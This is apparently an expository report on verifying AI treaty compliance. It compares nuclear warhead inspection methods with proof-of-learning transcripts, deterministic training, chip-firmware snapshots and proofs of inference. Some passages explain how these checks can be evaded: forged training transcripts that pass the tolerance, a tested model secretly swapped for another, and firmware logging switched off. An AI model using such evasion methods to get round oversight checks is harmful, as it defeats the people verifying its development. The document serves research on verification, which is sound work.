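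Secrecy needs a stricter standard than detection because a prover cannot take back stolen weights, while a verifier that misses a continuing violation may still catch it later. Cankaya therefore allows practically no leakage from the place where the verifier's devices handle the prover's data.

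## How did nuclear inspectors plan to verify warheads without seeing inside them?

Arms control researchers worked on proofs about secret objects decades before anyone proposed such proofs for AI. Suppose two states agree to dismantle some of their nuclear warheads. The inspected state, or host, presents a sealed container and declares that it holds a warhead. The inspectors have to rule out a fake, because a host that dismantled fakes could keep its real warheads. But they can't look inside, because the design is one of the host's most closely guarded secrets and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars nuclear-weapon states from helping others acquire these weapons.

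Even radiation measured from outside a warhead reveals a lot about its design. In the Black Sea Experiment of 1989, the Soviet Union let American scientists record the gamma rays from one of its warheads. According to *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt, 2026), the resulting publications probably contain the most precise public knowledge of how a real nuclear weapon is built.

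Treaties have avoided the problem by verifying missiles and bombers instead of confirming that warheads are real. New START, the American–Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, limited the number of deployed strategic warheads but did not require inspectors to authenticate any of them. Its inspectors used a simple neutron counter only to confirm that an object declared non-nuclear was not a warhead.

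### Information barriers

An information barrier is a device that measures something secret and shows the inspector only an agreed answer. Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) planned to use one in the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002 and aimed to put plutonium and uranium from weapons under permanent monitoring. *The Trilateral Initiative*, by Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the project, explains that the parties chose to confirm only that a container held plutonium of the kind and amount found in weapons, because establishing whether an object was a warhead would have raised far greater security concerns.

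The device would check attributes, which are properties agreed in advance. Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, list three:

- The container holds plutonium.
- The ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, as it is in Russian and American weapons.
- The mass of plutonium exceeds an agreed threshold.

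A gamma-ray detector and a neutron counter would take the measurements, and computers in a shielded cabinet would compare the results with the thresholds. Only a yes or no would leave the cabinet. A Russian laboratory in Sarov later built such a system and demonstrated it to Russian and American specialists in June 2009. According to *AVNG system objectives and concept*, the system had a mass threshold of 2 kg and showed a green or red light for each attribute.

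The design had two modes. In open mode, inspectors could measure unclassified samples and see all the data, while in secure mode they saw only the yes-or-no result. The measuring equipment received no signal about which mode was on, so inspectors could trust that it worked the same way in both. If anyone broke into the cabinet in secure mode, a separate circuit cut the power, which erased the data.

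This secrecy also made faults hard to diagnose. Langner and colleagues describe two American prototypes that had intermittent problems in secure mode but not in open mode, where engineers could have traced the cause. They suggest letting the host read error codes on a private display, using a one-way connection to assure the inspectors that the host was not tampering with the device.

### Why each side distrusted the device

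The host has to be sure that the device contains no hidden channel that leaks the host's secrets, and the inspectors have to be sure that it contains no hidden switch that turns the light green for a fake warhead. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2012) call the host's check certification and the inspectors' check authentication. The two checks interfere with each other. The device will probably stay with the host before an inspection, which gives the host opportunities to tamper with it. Once the device has measured a real warhead, the host has good reason not to let inspectors take the device home and open it.

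Britain and Norway tried to build trust by designing a device together, starting in 2007. In June 2009 they held an exercise at a mock dismantlement facility in Norway. Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played the nuclear-armed host, and Britain played the inspector. The UK-Norway Initiative (2010) reports that the exercise included the first field test of two prototypes of the device. A later version checked the ratio of plutonium isotopes, and the partners published its software and circuit diagrams. Both sides can study the published design, but they still have to establish that the chips in the device match it.

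The Trilateral Initiative ended before its parties had solved this problem. Shea writes that they were close to a model agreement in November 2001, but the new Bush and Putin administrations did not support the work as their predecessors had. In its final report, the joint working group found no technical obstacle to verification, but Shea counted the authentication of instruments among the unresolved issues, according to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative on the IAEA Verification*. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, conclude that after thirty years of research, no information barrier had satisfied both a host and an inspector.

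### Attributes and templates

The host also knows exactly what an attribute measurement will miss, and better electronics would not fix this weakness. If a warhead contained 4 kg of plutonium and the threshold was 2 kg, the host could keep almost half the plutonium and still get a green light.

The alternative is to compare each object with a template, a reference warhead that the inspectors already believe is genuine. They could obtain one by choosing a missile on active duty at random and taking a warhead from it. A template test can detect much smaller changes. In computer simulations by Glaser and colleagues, removing 800 grams of plutonium from a warhead's core showed up clearly. But an information barrier that uses a template has to store the reference measurement, which is secret.

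### A measurement that never records the secret

Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014), in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, proposed a way to compare warheads without recording anything secret. It uses bubble detectors, which contain tiny droplets of liquid that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. They need no electronics, and an inspector can read them by counting the bubbles. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, set out how an inspection would work:

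1. The two sides agree on a total, N_max, which is the number of bubbles that a detector would collect if nothing stood between it and the neutron source.
2. The host measures in private how many neutrons pass through one of its warheads to each detector position. It then exposes fresh detectors to neutrons until each holds the difference between that number and N_max. It prepares one such set for the reference warhead and one for every warhead under inspection.
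3. The inspectors choose the angle of the measurement and decide at random which set to use with which warhead.
4. The neutron source irradiates each warhead, while both sides monitor the dose with their own instruments.
5. Both sides count the bubbles and apply a statistical test that they agreed on beforehand.

Suppose N_max is 1,200, and consider three detectors behind different parts of a warhead. The numbers are invented.

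| | Behind a thick part | Behind a thin part | Near the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubbles the host preloads | 900 | 500 | 100 |
| Bubbles added through a real warhead | 300 | 700 | 1,100 |
| Total for a real warhead | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Bubbles added through a fake | 450 | 700 | 1,100 |
| Total for the fake | 1,350 | 1,200 | 1,200 |

A real warhead gives the same total neutron count everywhere, so the image is flat and shows nothing about the warhead's shape. A fake leaves a visible excess where it lets too many neutrons through.

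Actual counts vary by chance. When neutrons arrive independently at a steady rate, the counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. With a mean of 1,200, the standard deviation is √1,200, or about 35, so the fake's 1,350 is roughly four standard deviations too high. If N_max were 5,000, the value in one of Glaser's simulations, the same fake would be about twice as many standard deviations too high.

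The noise also protects the secret. If the host could load exactly 900 bubbles into the first detector, only the 300 added through the warhead would vary, and the total would have a variance of 300 instead of 1,200. An inspector who saw many of these totals could work out the 300 from their spread. Because the host preloads the detectors with neutrons, the 900 varies too. The sum of two independent Poisson counts is also a Poisson count, so the total has a mean and variance of 1,200. The inspectors could have generated these numbers themselves without a warhead, which makes the protocol zero-knowledge.

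This guarantee depends on accurate preloads. An error of 18 bubbles in the host's private measurement would be undetectable in a single total, but it would appear in the average if the host used the same measurement to prepare detectors for dozens of warheads. Philippe and colleagues point out that the host can make this error as small as it likes by measuring for longer. A host that cheats also loses the guarantee, because the excess in the image shows how the fake differs from a real warhead.

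### Why the inspectors choose at random

Without the random choice in step 3, the host could preload detectors to match a fake, and the fake would then produce a flat image. The preloads work like a commitment, because the host has to fix them before it knows which warhead each set will be used to test.

Philippe and colleagues calculate the host's best chance of cheating. Suppose it presents nine fakes alongside the one reference warhead. It prepares nine sets of detectors that match the fakes and one that matches the reference. All ten images will be flat only if the inspectors happen to give the reference its own set, which has a probability of 1 in 10. Otherwise the reference and one of the fakes both get the wrong set. If the statistical test misses this 10% of the time, the host escapes detection with probability

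0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.

A second round with fresh detectors reduces this to 0.19², or about 4%, and a third to less than 1%.

The inspectors also have to know that the host has not swapped the detectors. *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* describes a scheme in which the inspector makes each detector with a complex internal structure and records how it scatters laser light, to identify it later. The host can cut open a random selection of detectors to look for anything hidden inside.

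### Tests on stand-ins

Philippe and colleagues tested the neutron protocol at Princeton with two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium under a metal cover. Seven detectors recorded each arrangement, and ten exposures gave an effective N_max of 1,191. The arrangement identical to the reference gave a flat result within the expected noise. The test clearly exposed three of the four fakes: one with the pattern swapped from left to right, one with an extra steel cube and one with a steel cube missing. The fourth, which had an aluminium cube in place of a steel one, produced a deviation; a matching object would produce one at least that large 1.3% of the time. The researchers recommend a stricter criterion or more measurements for differences of that size. They used only one angle and one neutron energy.

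Fast neutrons have trouble distinguishing some materials, so a fake of the right shape could pass if the host chose its substitute well. In 2016 Kemp, Danagoulian and two colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) proposed a method that responds to individual isotopes. Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2017), in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, describe how it works. Each isotope absorbs gamma rays at a few exact energies and then emits gamma rays of its own. A beam that has passed through a warhead therefore has fewer rays left at those energies. It then hits a foil containing the same isotopes, and detectors measure what the foil emits. In simplified form, the signal at one of these energies is proportional to

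e^(−aD) × (1 − e^(−bX)).

Here D is the thickness of the isotope in the warhead, X is its thickness in the foil, and a and b are constants. The host keeps X secret, so the inspectors cannot find D from this one signal. A thicker warhead with a thicker foil could produce the same value. The inspectors can still compare two warheads by using the same foil for both.

Vavrek and colleagues tested this with plates of depleted uranium between sheets of plastic, and made the fakes by replacing uranium with lead of the same mass per unit area. When they replaced all the uranium, the signal differed from the template's by 7.9 to 10.7 standard deviations. When they replaced half, it differed by 4.6. A genuine object measured again the next day differed by 1.7, below the alarm threshold of 3. Each measurement took about an hour.

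Real warheads would be much harder to measure than the test objects, which had 11 to 17 grams of material per square centimetre in the beam's path. Published models of warheads have about 50 to 200. The isotopes that fuel weapons also give signals two to five times weaker. Vavrek and colleagues estimate that a dedicated facility costing about $5 million would need 15 to 20 minutes per angle for one uranium design and about five hours for the hardest plutonium design.

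The MIT method is not strictly zero-knowledge, because the inspectors see the foil's spectrum. By combining signals at several energies, they might get enough equations to solve for D. The host can guard against this by placing extra plates of warhead material in the beam, so the inspectors learn at most the combined thickness of the warhead and the plates. Measurements from many angles could also reveal the warhead's shape. Fichtlscherer and colleagues reconstructed simple spheres with up to three layers from 1,030 simulated single-number readings. They did not break the full protocol, because they left the foil out of their model and assumed a symmetrical object with a known centre. But their result is a reason to limit the number of measurements, just as an AI agreement would have to limit yes/no questions.

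No treaty has adopted any of these methods. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues report in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (2026) that no state has yet tried to verify the dismantlement of nuclear weapons under an agreement with another state.

### Old and simple electronics

Kütt and Glaser wanted electronics that both sides could trust, so they built an information barrier using an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor, the MOS 6502, has 4,237 transistors, while a modern one has billions. Hobbyists have photographed the chip, reconstructed its complete circuit and built working copies from individual transistors. The chip was designed in the 1970s, when nobody could have planned a hidden flaw to defeat an inspection device that did not exist yet. It is also too weak to run much hidden software alongside the measurement.

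The device records 262,144 gamma rays, sorts them into twelve energy ranges and compares the totals with a template, which takes two to three minutes. Kütt and Glaser found that the device can detect subtle differences between radiation sources. Inspectors still have to check its software, and the device has to store the secret template.

Kowitt and colleagues went further and built a circuit that uses no software. It consists of about 500 ordinary components, such as resistors and transistors, each large enough for an inspector to X-ray or test individually. The circuit counts neutrons in two agreed energy ranges and displays the totals on a row of lights. Only 15 of the components carry the raw signal. In a test, the circuit distinguished highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium by six standard deviations. Kowitt and colleagues have not yet worked out how to authenticate the detector,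 the cables and the neutron source.

They suggest that the inspectors supply several copies of the equipment and the host take apart all but two. If the inspectors doctored two out of ten copies, the chance that both would be left intact is 1 in 45. But a single doctored copy would be left intact one time in five, so a host worried about even one leak would want more copies.

This approach can help with only a small part of AI verification. The Apple IIe's processor runs at one million cycles per second, and an H100 can perform about a billion operations in the time one of those cycles takes. An old chip could compare two hashes and switch on a light, but re-running even a small part of a large training run requires modern chips.

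### How far the comparison with AI holds

Panda and McKeon observe that writers on AI often mix up two kinds of nuclear verification. IAEA safeguards check that a state's civilian nuclear programme stays civilian, while arms control verification checks whether states keep to limits they agreed with each other. Proving claims about AI to a rival belongs to the second kind, but it differs from verifying warheads in several ways.

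Inspectors can look for a reference warhead on a deployed missile, because a state is unlikely to rely on fakes for its defence, but Vavrek and colleagues still regard proving that the reference is genuine as an open problem. No such reference exists for a lawful training run. Two lawful runs can differ in their data, architecture and size, so a mismatch between them is not evidence of a violation. A template can verify the claim that a particular model is running, because the model that passed the safety tests can serve as the reference. This comparison is more exact for models than for warheads, since a hash reveals a change in a single weight and involves no counting noise. Claims about training need attributes instead, such as total compute below 10^24 FLOP, and the prover again knows what those attributes leave out.

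A host that cheats on dismantlement passes off a fake as a real warhead, so inspectors need to confirm that something is present. A state that cheats on a compute limit instead hides a training run or makes it look smaller. Inspectors used New START's neutron counter to confirm that a warhead was absent, which is closer to checking a compute limit, but they could use it only on objects they already knew about.

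The result of a warhead test also depends on the physical object itself, because the neutrons pass through whatever is in the container, whereas a proof about a dataset covers only the file that the prover committed to. Information barriers are easier to adapt to AI, and proposals for rooms where a state could test a rival's model use the same idea of releasing only an agreed answer.

Disarmament is much harder to verify for AI than for warheads because a model's weights can be copied. Under the Trilateral plan, inspectors would have sealed and tracked the plutonium until a plant had converted it to reactor fuel, and the same plutonium could not be in two places at once. A state that deletes a model's weights in front of inspectors may still have a copy elsewhere, so having inspectors watch the deletion does little to verify a ban on an existing model.

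Finally, warheads can be counted. In the last data exchanges under New START, the United States and Russia together declared 2,893 deployed warheads. Training runs have no natural unit to count, because a developer can pause a run, split it or continue it from an old checkpoint. Chips are easier to count, but small errors in the count matter more. Shea recalls that the Trilateral working group treated the loss of about 1% of the monitored material as potentially significant and planned its samples around that figure. In a stock of 100,000 H100s, a hidden 1% running at half speed could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 23 days.

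## Can a developer prove how a model was trained by keeping a record?

A training run is a computation, so a verifier with a good enough record can repeat parts of it and compare the results. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) presents a protocol of the same name for doing this, designed for commercial disputes. A company could use it to prove that it had trained a model that someone else claimed to own, or to check that a contractor had done the training it charged for.

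### What the prover records

During training, the prover saves a training transcript, which contains:

- a checkpoint of the weights every k steps
- a list of the training examples that went into each step
- hashes of those examples
- the settings of the run, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights

The prover encrypts the transcript so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it with a date. The prover can hold back the training examples until the verifier asks for some of them, because the hashes prevent it from substituting others.

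Checkpoints take up most of the space in the record. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that one copy of Llama 3.1 405B's weights takes up about 810 GB, so 100 copies need about 81 TB, which is modest for a large data centre. Developers save some of these checkpoints anyway.

### How the verifier checks the record

The verifier first checks the starting weights. If the prover claims to have started from random numbers, the verifier uses a statistical test to compare the weights in each layer with the distribution the prover declared. In experiments by Jia and colleagues, a small image-recognition network failed this test after an average of seven training steps, and a larger one failed after a single step. If the run started from an existing model, the prover also needs a transcript of that model's training.

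The verifier then measures how far the weights moved between successive checkpoints. For each epoch (one pass through the training data), it picks the largest moves and repeats the training steps that produced them. It accepts those steps if its result lies within a set distance, δ, of the recorded checkpoint.

In an example with invented numbers, a model has only two weights, an epoch has 400 steps, and the prover saves a checkpoint every 100 steps.

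| Steps | Weights before | Weights after | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | (0.00, 0.00) | (0.60, 0.00) | 0.6 |
| 101–200 | (0.60, 0.00) | (0.60, 0.50) | 0.5 |
| 201–300 | (0.60, 0.50) | (1.20, 1.30) | 1.0 |
| 301–400 | (1.20, 1.30) | (1.50, 1.30) | 0.3 |

The weights moved furthest in steps 201–300. The verifier loads the weights (0.60, 0.50), repeats those 100 steps with the same examples in the same order, and gets (1.21, 1.29). The distance from the recorded checkpoint is

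√(0.01² + 0.01²) ≈ 0.014.

If δ is 0.05, the segment passes. If the prover had recorded (1.30, 1.30) instead, the distance would have been about 0.09 and the segment would have failed.

Jia and colleagues chose to check the largest weight changes because honest training usually proceeds in small steps, while a forger who joins unrelated checkpoints leaves a large jump between them. Checking only a few segments also spares the verifier most of the computation that training required.

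The verifier needs the tolerance δ because repeating an honest run does not give exactly the same weights. Jia and colleagues measured the difference in weights as a fraction of the distance between two models trained independently. For their small network, it was about 0.001 after one step and 0.955 after a full run of 78,000 steps. A verifier that repeated the whole run would end up with a model almost as far from the original as one trained independently. It therefore has to check short segments, starting each from a recorded checkpoint.

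### Why the tolerance lets forgeries through

A segment passes if it ends within δ of the verifier's result, even if training didn't produce it. In the example, a made-up checkpoint at (1.25, 1.30) would pass. The verifier can't set δ to zero, because it would then reject honest provers.

All seven designers of proof-of-learning later helped show how serious this weakness is. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) found that forged transcripts could pass with less computation than honest training. The forgeries worked across different settings of the protocol, unlike an earlier attack by other researchers that worked only under certain settings. The rule of checking the largest moves added a second weakness, because a forger who knows the rule can influence which segments the verifier repeats.

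A better choice of δ might help, but nobody understands hardware error well enough to distinguish honest error from forgery. Nor has anyone proved that forging a transcript must take a lot of computation. Someone who already has the finished weights might construct a plausible path to them with less computation than training requires, and ruling this out would require solving open problems in the theory of how neural networks learn. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody can build a provably robust version of the protocol without that theory.

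Even a repaired version would not be enough for a treaty. Jia and colleagues aimed only to make forging a record take at least as much work as training. That works in an ownership dispute, because a thief who has to do as much work as the owner gains nothing from the theft. But a state might be willing to do that work to hide what its model had learned.

### Replacing the tolerance with an exact match

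The incentive-secure protocol by Zhao and colleagues avoids the need for a tolerance by fixing the random choices in advance. The prover receives a random seed, a number that a program uses to generate the order of the training data and every other random choice. After each stage of training, the prover publishes a hash of the model's weights. The verifier then picks stages at random, so that a forger cannot influence the choice, and repeats them with the same seed. The results must match exactly.

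Zhao and colleagues tested this on small image-recognition models with one consumer graphics chip. Checking 50 of 1,000 epochs took a verifier 6.1% of the training time. The design uses five verifiers who vote on the result, so their checks together take about 30%. If provers never cheat, a paid verifier earns most by approving everything without looking. To give verifiers a reason to check, the prover trains some stages with a different seed, and verifiers earn a bonus for finding them. A rival state would want to check anyway, so it could do without the bonuses and the vote.

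Although the protocol gives up full soundness, its seeds and random checks would still be useful against a state. But an exact match requires both sides' chips to produce the same results. Where machines round differently, Zhao and colleagues suggest using high precision and a very small tolerance, which reduces the original problem but doesn't remove it.

### Testing whether the model learned from the declared data

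In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) aimed to catch a prover that lies about its training data, even if the lie takes more compute than honest training. This goal is closer to what a treaty needs.

They first prevent the prover from choosing a convenient starting point or order of data. The prover has to calculate its random seed s from the dataset:

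s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r).

Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the documents, and r is a random number that lets the prover run several experiments on the same data. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the documents. Changing one letter in one document completely changes the order. The prover also can't design a document to push the weights in a chosen direction, because it doesn't know what the weights will be when training reaches that document.

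The verifier then tests whether the model remembers the declared documents. A language model's loss on a passage measures how badly it predicts the text. Choi and colleagues define memorisation as

average loss on passages kept out of training − loss on this passage.

Choi and colleagues found that a model's memorisation of a passage jumps just after it trains on that passage, then slowly fades. If the prover says the model saw certain passages between checkpoints 8 and 9, the jump should appear at checkpoint 9. The researchers observed this when they trained GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI, on 8.8 billion tokens. They also observed it in the Pythia models, whose developers published the exact order of their training data. The effect was clearer in larger models, up to the largest size tested, one billion parameters.

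The verifier can use the same measurement to check whether the prover skipped some of the declared data. The verifier finds the jump in memorisation that 10% of the held-out passages fall below. If the model trained on all the declared passages, almost none of them will fall below that value. If the prover skipped half of them, about 5% of the declared passages will, because the skipped half behave like held-out passages. Dividing 5% by 10% gives 50%, which is an upper estimate of the share skipped. In the experiments, this test could distinguish a complete segment from one missing as little as 5% of its data.

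The tests also detected checkpoints that training had not produced and transcripts stitched together from two runs. In the stitched transcripts, the model's memory of earlier passages ended abruptly at the point where the runs were joined.

Undeclared data is much harder to find, because the verifier doesn't know which passages to test. When Choi and colleagues secretly added computer code amounting to 5% of one segment's data, the weights moved noticeably further than in other segments, and rerunning that segment confirmed the mismatch. They acknowledge that a modest amount of extra data in a few segments would escape detection. This is a serious gap for a ban on particular data, since a list of pathogen sequences could be tiny relative to the rest of the dataset. The protocol also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which the model generates much of its training data during training,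 so the prover can't hash that data beforehand.

The verifier can run the new tests with about 1.3% of the original training compute if it samples 1% of the data, not counting any training segments it repeats. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 12 days on 1,000 H100s at half their peak speed. Choi and colleagues present their tests as a starting point for others to attack and improve, and do not claim that the tests are provably sound.

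### Why two chips give different answers

A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after every operation, so the order of additions can change the result. Suppose a chip keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100. Adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

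An AI chip divides each large sum among thousands of parallel threads. Chips with different numbers of processing units divide it differently, and even on one chip, memory delays can change the order in which the partial sums arrive. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained the same models on three types of Nvidia chip with the same software, seed and data order. With the software's deterministic settings on, repeated runs on one type of chip gave identical weights, but runs on different types gave different weights.

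There are three main remedies.

**Fixed order of addition.** *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) rewrites the basic operations of a neural network so that every chip adds numbers in the same order. A chip can still calculate different entries of a matrix in parallel, but it has to add up the terms of each entry in sequence, which slows training. The method also requires all the chips to follow the same standard for arithmetic, so the software supports only 32-bit numbers, while developers train most large models mainly with 16-bit numbers.

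**Recorded rounding.** Srivastava and colleagues calculate with more digits than the model needs and then round off the extra ones, which removes most of the differences between chips. Results can still differ when a number falls near a rounding boundary. If one chip gets 2.4999 and another gets 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The prover records which way it rounded, and the verifier copies that choice in borderline cases. A dishonest prover could choose its roundings to favour one outcome, but only among models that honest training with the declared data could have produced.

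The main drawback of this method is the amount of storage it needs. For GPT-2, the log took about 20 MB for each step of 512 tokens, or about 40 kB per token. At that rate, the log for the 15.6 trillion tokens of Llama 3.1 405B would fill about 600,000 one-terabyte drives, without accounting for the model's larger size. The verifier used only about 20 of the recorded choices per step, so a way to predict which ones it would use would save almost all of this space.

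**Deterministic kernels.** A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a chip. If both sides use the same type of chip, they can choose kernels that always add numbers in the same order. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 10%. That is well below the figures for the other two remedies, although those were measured on other models and chips.

| Remedy | What the researchers trained | Extra time | Exact match across chip types |
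|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order (Arun and colleagues) | Llama model with 1 billion parameters, on one A100 chip | 67% | Yes, for chips that follow the same standard |
| Fixed order (Arun and colleagues) | The same model, on one older T4 chip | 374% | Yes, for chips that follow the same standard |
| Recorded rounding (Srivastava and colleagues) | GPT-2 and an image-recognition network | 20–40% for the prover, 30–70% for the verifier | Yes, on the three types tested |
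| Deterministic kernels (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) | Llama model with 7 billion parameters, on eight H100s | 1.6–8.2% | Not guaranteed |

None of these tests came close to the size of a leading training run, which uses thousands of chips that must also add their results together. The hardest case is tensor parallelism, in which several chips share the calculations within each layer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that existing deterministic settings slow communication between these chips by 64–89%. They propose a special kernel to avoid this, but nobody has yet shown that it works at full scale.

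Deterministic kernels may also not suit rival states. If each state trusts only chips made in its own country, the verifier will want to repeat the prover's steps on a different type of chip and will need one of the other two remedies to get an exact match.

### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

When a trainer and an auditor carry out the same training run and get different weights, a judge can find out which one is wrong without repeating the whole run. In the scheme by Srivastava and colleagues, the auditor retrains the model and builds a Merkle tree of its checkpoints, as the trainer did. If the two roots differ, the parties compare hashes further down the tree, halving the range each time. With a million checkpoints, they need only 20 comparisons to find the first checkpoint that differs. The judge then needs to examine only the training between that checkpoint and the one before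 it.

The Verde protocol goes further and narrows the dispute to a single operation, such as one matrix multiplication. Suppose each party sends 100 hashes in every round. Three rounds will then identify one step out of a million. The parties have to repeat about 1% of the training run to produce the finer checkpoints. Within the disputed step, they compare hashes of what went into and came out of each operation. The referee settles the first disagreement in one of three ways:

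- If the parties disagree about which operation comes next, the referee consults the agreed design of the model.
- If they disagree about an input, the referee traces it back to a checkpoint or an earlier result that both accept.
- If they disagree about the output, the referee carries out the operation. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

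Both schemes assume that at least one party is honest. If every trainer in Verde reports a wrong result, the referee will accept a wrong result. The assumption is reasonable in a market, where a customer can hire several competing companies and pay them to expose one another's errors. But a government can order all its companies to report the same false result, so a rival state could count only on itself to be honest. It would have to repeat the entire training run, which would give it a copy of the model.

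A dispute protocol could still help once a verifier has found a mismatch in a sampled segment. If the two states can reproduce each other's results exactly, the verifier could show a joint secretariat the one multiplication that the prover got wrong. This would be much stronger evidence than a claim that two sets of weights differ, and it would protect the prover from a false accusation. The secretariat would have to see some of the prover's numbers to check the multiplication.

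### What a valid transcript proves and reveals

If the checks were sound, a valid transcript would show that the declared starting weights, data and settings lead to the declared model. The verifier could then calculate how much compute that training took, search the data for banned material and see what share of the steps used reinforcement learning. The transcript would not show how much compute went into producing the data, so if another model generated the training text, the verifier would need that model's records too.

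Whoever repeats the training sees nearly everything the prover wants to keep secret. Each segment begins with a full checkpoint, so checking a single segment late in the run gives the verifier a model almost as good as the finished one. The amount of data it sees depends on the number of epochs. If the verifier repeats a fraction g of the steps in each of E epochs, Jia and colleagues expect it to see a fraction

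1 − (1 − g)^E

of the dataset. Repeating 12 of 390 steps per epoch reveals 3% of the data in a run with one epoch, but 99.8% in a run with 200.

Choi and colleagues assume that the prover trusts the verifier with this material. If it doesn't, they suggest repeating the training on a computer cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection, so that the verifier receives only hashes. Another option is to replace the repeated training with a zero-knowledge proof.

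A transcript is also evidence only about the run it describes. A state could report one run honestly and leave out another, or invent records of harmless work to explain what its chips were doing during a secret run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore want evidence from outside the prover's control, such as hashes of the traffic between machines in a data centre, computed by a device the auditor owns.

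### Using the chips as witnesses

Shavit proposes getting this evidence from the chips themselves:

1. At random moments, a chip's firmware, its built-in control software, briefly stops the chip and saves the part of the model's weights in its memory. It also stores a hash of them where the prover cannot change it.
2. For each of these snapshots, the prover supplies hashes of a training transcript that accounts for it.
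3. The two sides check together that the transcript would lead to the saved weights.
4. Inspectors examine randomly chosen chips. They compare the serial numbers and logs with the prover's declarations and look for signs of tampering.

The random timing matters because a prover that knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each snapshot. A snapshot contains millions or billions of numbers, so Shavit considers it plausible, though not proved, that a prover could not find a false transcript leading to exactly those numbers. Choi and colleagues attempt to provide the checks needed in step 3.

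Inspectors need to find only one chip that took part in a banned run. Suppose a state has 100,000 H100s, the limit is 10^24 FLOP and each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average. By Shavit's formula, inspectors would need to make about 7,600 chip inspections a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run of twice the limit within 30 days of its end. The run has to be twice the limit because snapshots from the first half would look the same as those from a lawful run. With a limit of 10^25 FLOP, about 770 inspections a year would be enough.

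Shavit estimates that a worldwide stock of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would require 232,000 inspections a year for runs of about 10^25 FLOP. This would take about 232 inspectors if each could check 1,000 chips a year. For comparison, the IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021.

The scheme depends on firmware that a state with unlimited physical access to its chips could probably defeat. Shavit relies on inspectors to notice the damage that most such attacks leave. A chip maker could also help its own government by signing firmware with a hidden way to switch off the logging, a serious concern if the main supplier is based in one of the rival states. Some chips would need an exemption because they do other work, such as climate modelling, that the firmware cannot reliably distinguish from training. Many older chips lack the necessary security features. Shavit therefore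 limits the guarantee to chips that the prover allows the verifier to monitor, and a state could still train on the rest without leaving a transcript.

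## Can an answer be tied to one particular model?

A training transcript ends with a finished model, but it gives no evidence about which model a state uses afterwards. Suppose an agreement allows each state to run only models that have passed safety tests. A state could submit a cautious model for testing and then run a more capable one, or give the tested model further training that removes its safeguards. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, notes that outside evaluators cannot confirm that the model they tested is the one in use.

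Companies face a similar temptation because a provider can save money by secretly answering with a smaller model, as Qu, Sun and colleagues point out in *zkGPT*. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) adds that the quality of a response does not reliably indicate which model wrote it.

*Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) describes a more ambitious use for such checks, which could help verify a pause on training. If a state could show that its monitored chips run only permitted models, it would also show that those chips are not training new ones.

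The prover can tie an answer to a model with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed weights produced the answer. Rerunning the model on a sample of prompts and comparing the results takes less computation. Secure hardware can also sign a statement of which model it ran, but the verifier has to trust the hardware.

### The steps of a proof

A proof of inference supports a statement of the form "the model with this commitment, given this prompt, produces this reply". The prover and verifier go through five steps:

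1. The prover commits to the weights, once for each model.
2. The prover rewrites the model as a calculation with whole numbers.
3. It runs this version on the prompt and keeps the intermediate results.
4. It proves that each matrix product is correct with a method called sumcheck, and that every other function is correct with table lookups.
5. The verifier checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the reply, without seeing the weights.

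The whole numbers belong to a finite field, so they run from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p and then wrap around, like the hours on a clock. If p is 101, then 60 + 60 = 19. Fields are useful because two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. In a large field, a false polynomial therefore differs from the true one at almost every point, so a verifier who checks a random point is very likely to detect it.

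### Checking a sum with sumcheck

Most of a language model's computation consists of matrix products, and each entry in a product is a sum of weights multiplied by inputs. Take an entry with the weights 2, 1, 3 and 5 and the inputs 4, 3, 1 and 2:

2 × 4 + 1 × 3 + 3 × 1 + 5 × 2 = 24.

The prover wants to convince the verifier that the sum is 24 without making it add up the terms. The two sides number the four positions in binary as 00, 01, 10 and 11. One polynomial gives the weights at these positions and another gives the inputs:

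w(u, v) = 2 + u − v + 3uv

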